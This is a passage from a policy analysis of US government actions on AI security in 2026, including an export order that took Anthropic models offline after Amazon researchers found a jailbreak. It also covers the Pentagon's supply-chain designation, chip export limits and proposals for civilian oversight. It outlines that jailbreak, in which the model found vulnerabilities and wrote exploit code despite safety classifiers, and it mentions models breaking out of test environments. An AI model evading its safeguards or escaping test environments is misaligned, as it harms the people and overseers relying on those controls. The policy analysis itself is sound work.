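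The delays suggest that treaties last longer than habits of cooperation. Seven governments could stop attending meetings within a week, but leaving the landmine treaty took parliamentary votes, formal notice and a six-month wait. Three cases are too few to be sure, and two of them involve the same war. The countries that left the landmine treaty had also destroyed their stocks, so they had no mines to use immediately. A country that paused AI training under a treaty would probably keep its chips and engineers, and could resume training the day it left.

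## AI security measures that have already been withdrawn

The US government has already withdrawn several security measures on AI. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's two newest models offline and let them return within three weeks. A court struck down part of a Pentagon ban on the same company, and officials dropped some limits on chip exports or gave them up in negotiations. In most of these cases, part of the measure stayed in force or another measure replaced it.

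### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

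Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that followed.

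At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

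Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

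On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The public still could not use Fable 5, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

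He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also said researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outsiders could not check this because the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

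In return for having the licence requirement lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own announcement gave more detail, offering officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter includes no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

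### Whether using a model is an export

If a California company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, export law treats this as an export to India. This rule on *deemed exports* is why an order about exports could affect Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

It is much less clear that the law covers customers. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so a lawyer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets back an answer but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department still treated access like hers as an export.

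The Commerce Department had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

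The department could argue that access to a model eventually gives the technology away, because a rival can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. The possibility of distillation therefore probably doesn't make access to a model a deemed export either.

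Rozenshtein (2026) offers a better argument for the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build cyber-attack tools. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. It also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a ban on users from every foreign country.

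The case for controlling the weights is stronger, since anyone who has them can run the model. But customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of those employees to fix the problem.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is not neutral. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global (2026)).

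### Why the government acted

The administration presented the order as a precaution. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. American officials had also worried that a foreign partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. That worry would help explain why the order focused on foreigners, even though an American criminal could have used Amazon's jailbreak just as easily.

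The evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous is weak. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. If they were right, removing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers. Officials might reply that one successful jailbreak suggests others are possible, and that a worse one could have exposed the full abilities of Mythos.

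Critics suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on models with comparable abilities. But the original warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order after a technical fix. OpenAI also had to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. These last three facts don't rule out hostility towards Anthropic, but they make it less convincing as the whole explanation.

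Rasser avoids discussing motive. He argues that even a sound warning needs a regular process, and he wants Congress to create an agency to provide one. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise calls the administration's approach volatile. This criticism has the strongest evidence, because much of it comes from the government. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require a review, because the Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence.

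### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The earlier dispute was about limits on military use. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for most purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but its contract terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which is meant for goods and services essential to national security.

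After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally made the supply-chain designation under two laws. The Pentagon's staff then had 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products.

The two laws led to opposite results in court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's directive and the first designation, and on 27 August she ruled against both. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives her reasons. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and its records showed no concern about the company's supply chain before March. The government relied mainly on a four-page memo and had since backed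 away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after installation. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it.

The second designation was made under a 2018 law that sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

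The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts, but the majority held that motive did not matter because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so it could build in limits that the Pentagon did not want. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive sabotage and that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

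CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. The ruling also lets officials treat a developer's openly stated safety limits as a security threat. In March the Pentagon objected that Anthropic's limits on military use were too strict, and in June the Commerce Department objected that the company's safeguards against hacking were too weak. Both used national-security law to press their objections.

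In practice Anthropic won back much of its other government work. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. The label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors run for it. But Lin noted in August that the government was discussing using Mythos in several sensitive areas. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

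### Chip limits dropped, traded and tightened

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy, exempted 18 close partners, and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying that it "stifled American innovation". In the same press release, it announced stronger controls on chips, including a warning that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law.

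Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters because officials can resume enforcing a rule more easily than they can write a new one. Dropping the rule also removed what would have been the clearest legal category for model weights. In June 2026 Lutnick instead used emergency powers that fit the case less well, so deregulation in 2025 may have made the later intervention more improvised.

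Limits on chip sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told the chip company Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By July officials were promising licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 per cent. The next month the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials could consider these sales case by case.

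Supporters said selling the chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that giving the US Treasury a share of the price doesn't make a chip that helps China's army less dangerous. The payments made the chips look more like a matter for trade bargaining, but sellers still needed licences. The department tightened the limits again in November 2026.

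### The replaced memorandum

In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum with one that moved some responsibility from the civilian AI Safety Institute towards the NSA and returned nothing to civilian control. Neither memorandum gave the security agencies direct power over private developers.

### What each reversal changed

| Measure | Language | Institution | Legal power |
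|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Still about the risk of diversion to foreign militaries | Officials promised earlier access to future models | Licence requirement withdrawn, but the department still claims the power |
| Pentagon label, first law | Officials still said they could not trust Anthropic | Civilian agencies can use Claude | Struck down, though the government can appeal |
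| Pentagon label, 2018 law | As above | Claude barred from Pentagon systems | In force, with a rehearing requested |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Described as a burden on innovation | Commerce still licenses chips | Rescinded or unenforced since May 2025 |
| Limits on H20 and H200 chips | Partly about trade and revenue | The president bargained with companies | Licences still required, and limits tightened in November 2026 |
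| 2024 memorandum | More about speed, less about caution | Larger role for the NSA | Replaced by another security memorandum |

Jonathan Luke Austin and Philippe Beaulieu-Brossard argued in *(De)securitisation dilemmas* (2017) that securitization and desecuritization can happen at the same time. For example, a government might tell the public that an extremist group is a grave threat while insisting that the religion the group claims to represent is not.

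American AI policy seems to fit this pattern. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created voluntary reviews and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under another law. But a large government is always tightening some policies and loosening others, so two opposite moves in the same month may be a coincidence. The pattern is more informative if the loosening depended on the tightening.

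By that test, the lifting of the export order is the clearest example. Lutnick made it conditional on Anthropic's commitments, so the company regained its customers by giving security officials a larger role in its future releases. The May 2025 announcement on chips is weaker evidence, because officials could have dropped the Diffusion Rule without warning anyone about Huawei. The new memorandum replaces one security policy with another, but this is not replacement in Hansen's sense, because no new threat took the place of an old one.

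Lin's ruling comes closest to moving AI safety out of national-security framing. She ended the first designation without asking Anthropic for anything in return, and her injunction prevents agencies from reviving it while the ruling stands. Lutnick, by contrast, can restore his licence requirement with another letter. Congress similarly put satellites back on the weapons list after a president had removed them.

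A company under pressure still has good reason to negotiate with officials rather than sue. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating. By mid-November, its lawsuits over the Pentagon label had lasted more than eight months and removed only part of the ban.

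## What moving AI safety back to civilian hands would require

In the earlier cases, six conditions helped an issue leave the control of security agencies or stay out of it:

- people with money or legal standing who wanted the change
- a court or legislature able to review the controls
- costs the public could see
- civilian uses that officials could separate from military ones
- a rival that made a similar move
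- a civilian body ready to take over

None of the cases clearly met all six requirements. Encryption, for example, came off the weapons export list without any concession from a rival. Because the requirements are drawn from a handful of cases, they can show where AI safety is in a weak position but cannot predict what will happen.

### Who is asking for civilian control

Software companies that were losing foreign sales helped get encryption off the US munitions list. AI companies have far more money, but some of the largest are asking for more government testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for making testing of the most advanced models mandatory "under the rule of law". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. A company could hold either position and still accept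 the NSA running the tests.

In September 2026 Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Their letter, which is on ARI's website, appeals to "our national security" as well as to product safety (ARI, 2026). A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Those figures do not show which agency people would trust instead.

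The clearest demand for civilian control is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would give the Commerce Department authority over advanced AI, on the argument that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) contrasts it with a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt models. Many people want AI regulation, but far fewer are specifically asking to take it away from security agencies.

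### Courts and Congress

Judges can review formal orders, as Judge Lin did when she struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the government on the other. No court has ruled on the June export order, but Rasser describes an argument from Legion LegalTech's abandoned lawsuit that another customer could use. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. If judges applied the doctrine to AI, the Commerce Department might be unable to repeat the June order without a new law.

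The voluntary review framework gives judges much less to examine. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act for a copy of it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). A win would let outsiders read the framework but would not change it.

Congress could assign AI safety to a civilian regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress by early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act draft had a Republican sponsor then.

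Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. His administration has shown little interest in a regulator. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AI meets this condition in the sense that both courts and Congress can act, though they have changed little so far.

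### Costs that people notice

The export order of June 2026 cut off customers around the world from Anthropic's newest models for 18 days, and Legion told the court that this was eroding its viability as a business. Rasser adds that sudden shutdowns could push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Like the encryption controls, the order gave companies reason to complain about lost sales.

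The harms of secret testing are much harder to see than those of shutdowns, so an administration that avoided further shutdowns could probably keep the tests without much opposition. AI therefore meets the condition for dramatic orders such as shutdowns, but not for routine reviews such as the secret tests, which are likely to last longer.

### Dividing the work

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that advanced AI can serve many purposes, unlike conventional tools built for a specific task. This makes it impractical for governments to sort models into civilian and military ones, as they did with some nuclear research, but they could divide the work of oversight instead.

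Civilian officials could set safety standards, investigate accidents and check whether developers keep their promises without learning how the NSA breaks into foreign networks. They could also fund research on keeping AI under human control. Security agencies would still watch foreign developers and help stop spies from stealing model weights. Tests of hacking ability are harder to assign, because a civilian tester needs some of the same knowledge as an attacker. The testers could still publish a model's overall result and keep the tasks secret. This division of work looks feasible, but the US government has not made it, so AI partly meets this condition.

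### Whether China would have to do the same

The United States could move the tests from the NSA to a civilian agency without any action by China, because the new testers could protect the same secrets. Publishing more results might help Chinese developers a little. But in a pause, the United States would give up part of its lead, so it would want China to stop too.

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither has accepted inspections or a limit on training. That prevents a mutual pause, but it does not prevent a country from moving AI safety to a civilian agency. Rasser would start with allies, which could recognize each other's security evaluations. The Commerce Department's testing centre already belongs to a network of ten governments that work on testing methods.

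### A civilian agency with enough staff

The Commerce centre is the obvious candidate in the United States, but it is much too small. According to Rasser, it had roughly 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million since 2024. That is about $12 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need seven times as much, $84 million a year. The centre has still completed more than 40 evaluations, so it would have experience to build on.

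Money alone would not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded, but the Commons committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among the gaps in British policy. Germany is setting up its own institute, which its National Security Council approved in June 2026. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as based in civilian agencies, which shows that security officials can start a body without running it. In California, civilian officials already enforce the state's transparency law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team that includes Ziosi, predicts that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

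Existing civilian bodies could develop the capacity to handle AI safety, but none in the United States could take over the NSA's tests next month.

### Neglect and technical management

Moving an issue out of security agencies doesn't guarantee that the public will debate it. In 1993 the Clinton administration made the environment part of national security policy, and the Pentagon created a senior post for "environmental security". The official's staff cleaned up polluted bases and worked with foreign armed forces on problems such as waste from Russian nuclear submarines. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, the phrase disappeared from the post's title and gradually from government policy.

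Rita Floyd interviewed many of the officials involved for *Security and the Environment* (2010). She concluded that the Clinton policy had mainly benefited the defence establishment, which was looking for new work after the Cold War. Under Bush, she found, the issue dropped off the agenda rather than returning to open politics, a result she calls *depoliticization*. From 2002 the Pentagon asked Congress to exempt its training from several environmental laws, and it got some of those exemptions.

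This resembles what Hansen calls silencing. The Environmental Protection Agency still regulated pollution, but it did not take over everything the Pentagon had been doing. A president could likewise end the NSA's tests of AI models by revoking an order, without giving the Commerce Department the money to continue them. Companies would then go back to testing their own models.

HIV/AIDS had a different outcome. On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue, chaired by US Vice President Al Gore. In July the Council passed Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic could threaten stability and asking for better prevention among peacekeepers. Some people who argued that HIV/AIDS was a security threat claimed that soldiers in many countries had far higher infection rates than civilians, but researchers later found the evidence for this weak.

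The Council did not pass another resolution devoted to AIDS until 2011. In the meantime, health and peacekeeping staff trained soldiers, distributed condoms and offered voluntary tests. Most treatment money came through health and aid programmes, such as the Global Fund, which opened in 2002. This was technical management, in which specialists did useful work with little argument over its aims. The open political fight was elsewhere, over whether poor countries could override drug patents, and governments settled part of it in a trade declaration in Doha in November 2001.

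The security argument probably helped AIDS get attention, but activists and falling drug prices also drove the response, so the argument's separate effect is hard to measure. Stefan Elbe warned in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006) that the security argument could shift work from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, and lead governments to treat soldiers and elites first.

AI safety could easily follow the same path, with engineers and auditors agreeing on tests while few people debate what the tests are for. Many of the choices are technical, such as how to measure a model's ability to write malicious code, but a standards committee has no special authority to make the non-technical ones, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for faster medical research.

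### The argument over leaving

Wæver and his co-authors call security "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics", but they still accept treating some issues as security matters. They ask people to weigh the attention and effort that a security claim can bring against the harm that security thinking usually does, such as the loss of public argument. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of the question of who may use advanced models, from open politics into national security.

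Floyd offers more definite rules in *The Morality of Security* (2019). A government may use security measures only against a real existential threat to something that deserves protection, and only if it expects them to do more good than harm and to work better than milder measures. Measures that met these tests at the start must end once the threat has been neutralized, and any that did not must end at once. Floyd also wants officials to announce the end publicly and act to prevent the measures from coming back. Such an announcement might not change how people talk, as Hansen warns, but people would know from it that they may object if officials keep using the measures.

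These rules give different answers for different parts of AI safety. Secrecy about a flaw in hospital software should end once hospitals have repaired it, which someone can check. The Pentagon's first designation of Anthropic should have ended immediately if, as Judge Lin found, officials imposed it to punish the company for criticism. Loss of control is a harder case, because nobody knows how to establish that the danger has passed. Someone who thinks the danger is existential could use Floyd's rules to justify security measures for decades, if milder ones would not work as well.

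Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that national-security framing makes AI less safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but in a democracy elected representatives and regulators had to decide whether that number was acceptable.

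For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. In a country of 340 million that would be 34,000 deaths a year, about as many as die on American roads, so he wanted designers to aim far lower. His publishing the number mattered more than its value, because it let others dispute it. Khlaaf and West complain that AI has no such agreed threshold. They argue that companies and some AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own, using fear of China and of speculative catastrophes to justify deploying military AI quickly. They also warn that weak military standards can spread to civilian systems, because engineers in the two fields borrow from each other.

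The record of 2026 only partly supports Khlaaf and West. Concern about China helped shorten the government's testing period from 90 days to 30. But ten days after signing the order on testing, the administration took Anthropic's models offline over a jailbreak that many experts considered minor. Security arguments made officials less cautious in the first case and more cautious in the second, and officials did not publish the level of risk they would accept either time. This supports Khlaaf and West's point about who sets the risk threshold more than their claim that it always falls. Their doubts about AI's military value predate Claude Mythos and are much less convincing now.

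People who want security agencies to keep the lead on AI safety usually cite the agencies' skill and access. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), a security-policy magazine, compares advanced AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and says disclosure rules cannot stop Chinese espionage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation report that found companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, adds that the United States must find out what its enemies can do with AI, which no product regulator would do.

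These are good reasons to keep security agencies involved in counter-espionage and foreign intelligence, but they do not show that an intelligence agency must decide which American models count as dangerous. The NSA could lend experts to a civilian agency, and Congress could give that agency the right to see models. But training enough civilian testers might take years, and moving the work before then could make the tests worse.

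Pressure for secrecy may also grow. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes security hawks who find it intolerable that anyone might soon run superintelligence on consumer hardware. If people could do that, a civilian regulator of a few large companies would cover only a small part of the problem, and officials would be tempted to watch individual users instead.

### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on American technological competitiveness, wants Congress to create an independent agency around the existing Commerce centre. The agency would review each advanced model for 30 days before release and record its findings. For an urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to check the specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the government justified it in writing within 30 days, and companies could challenge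 it in court.

The agency could choose from a range of responses:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A dangerous ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

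If this agency had existed on Friday 12 June 2026, it would have had until Monday to test Amazon's claim. If it had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, customers could have kept using Fable 5 while the company repaired it. If it had seen an acute threat, an emergency order could have lasted until mid-July, longer than the actual shutdown. The proposal would have required officials to give reasons that others could check, but it would not necessarily have made the government act more gently.

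Rasser expects critics to say that industry or the White House would control the agency. He would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, pay for it from the federal budget instead of company fees, and make Congress reauthorize it periodically. He would also require unclassified findings, though the agency would borrow NSA staff and produce some classified assessments.

Rasser's plan would give the government more power over AI companies than the June order does, since the reviews would be compulsory. It still counts as a move towards ordinary politics, because Congress would write the rules and judges could enforce them. The national-security language would change least, because Rasser defends the new agency as a way to beat China. He also does not propose repealing the export powers that Lutnick used, so a commerce secretary could try to bypass the agency.

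### Resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026 without named authors, proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models and would check safeguards during development. The proposal cites the examiners who oversee large banks and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. It says the AI examiners would be independent but does not specify which agency would employ them, so they could be NIST civil servants or staff on loan from an intelligence agency.

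Examiners could catch problems with models that a company uses internally, which a review before release would miss. But examiners who spend years inside one company may come to share its assumptions. American bank regulators rotate senior examiners every few years partly for this reason.

Following the banking model could also limit transparency. US law keeps most bank examination reports confidential, to protect the banks' business and prevent panic. The framework includes a commitment to publish its hazard scale within six months, but none to publish what the examiners find. If the examiners followed banking practice, the public would not learn which companies had broken the published rules.

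The framework goes further than Rasser on military AI. It would require risk assessments and independent tests before high-risk use, and companies that knowingly hid serious dangers could be liable for the harm. Khlaaf and West similarly argue that military AI should meet the standards that apply to other defence systems. The framework limits examiners to national security, so they would have no say over content moderation or business decisions and would not cover discrimination or most other consumer harms.

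### Independent auditors

Two proposals in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, put more weight on independent checks. Richards and Arrington note that people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset, and they argue for independent oversight after models broke out of their test environments. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can work under limits that outsiders can verify and audit.

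Auditors need to see more than the public does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies but accepts that some safety details should stay confidential. A published verdict with a short explanation could still show people whether a company had kept its commitments.

Private auditors have their own conflict of interest, because a company that pays for an audit can choose a lenient auditor next time. ARI's August blueprint (2026) would therefore start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only once there is a market "that can resist capture". Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the auditors. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says companies that broke the law would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation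 per day, which state attorneys general who joined the scheme could enforce.

An outside audit does not by itself reduce security agencies' authority. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, gave advanced AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors report only to the force, an intelligence official will still decide what the public learns. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a similarly modest project, which would add independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners to the June order without replacing the NSA.

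| | Rasser's agency | Resident examiners | Independent auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Still about security and China | Still about national security | Mixed |
| Institution | A new agency takes over reviews | Federal examiners, with standards set jointly by civilian and security agencies | Outsiders check companies, but the NSA could keep its role |
| Legal power | Set by Congress, with deadlines and court review | New duties and liability, set by Congress | Depends on whether audits are compulsory |
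| What would stay secret | Details of attacks and some risk assessments | Probably most findings about individual companies | Trade secrets, unrepaired flaws and classified tests |

All three designs concentrate on companies, though the framework also covers military contractors. Governments will also use advanced models in secret, and Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky uses that happen in secret. Inspectors with security clearances or a congressional committee would have to check those uses.

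The SAFE draft would make the largest institutional change. It would put government evaluators inside companies. The Commerce centre could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, so a civilian body could order a domestic slowdown under a public law. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in February 2027, those measures would not begin until August 2028. By then, the NSA could have been testing models under the current framework for two years.
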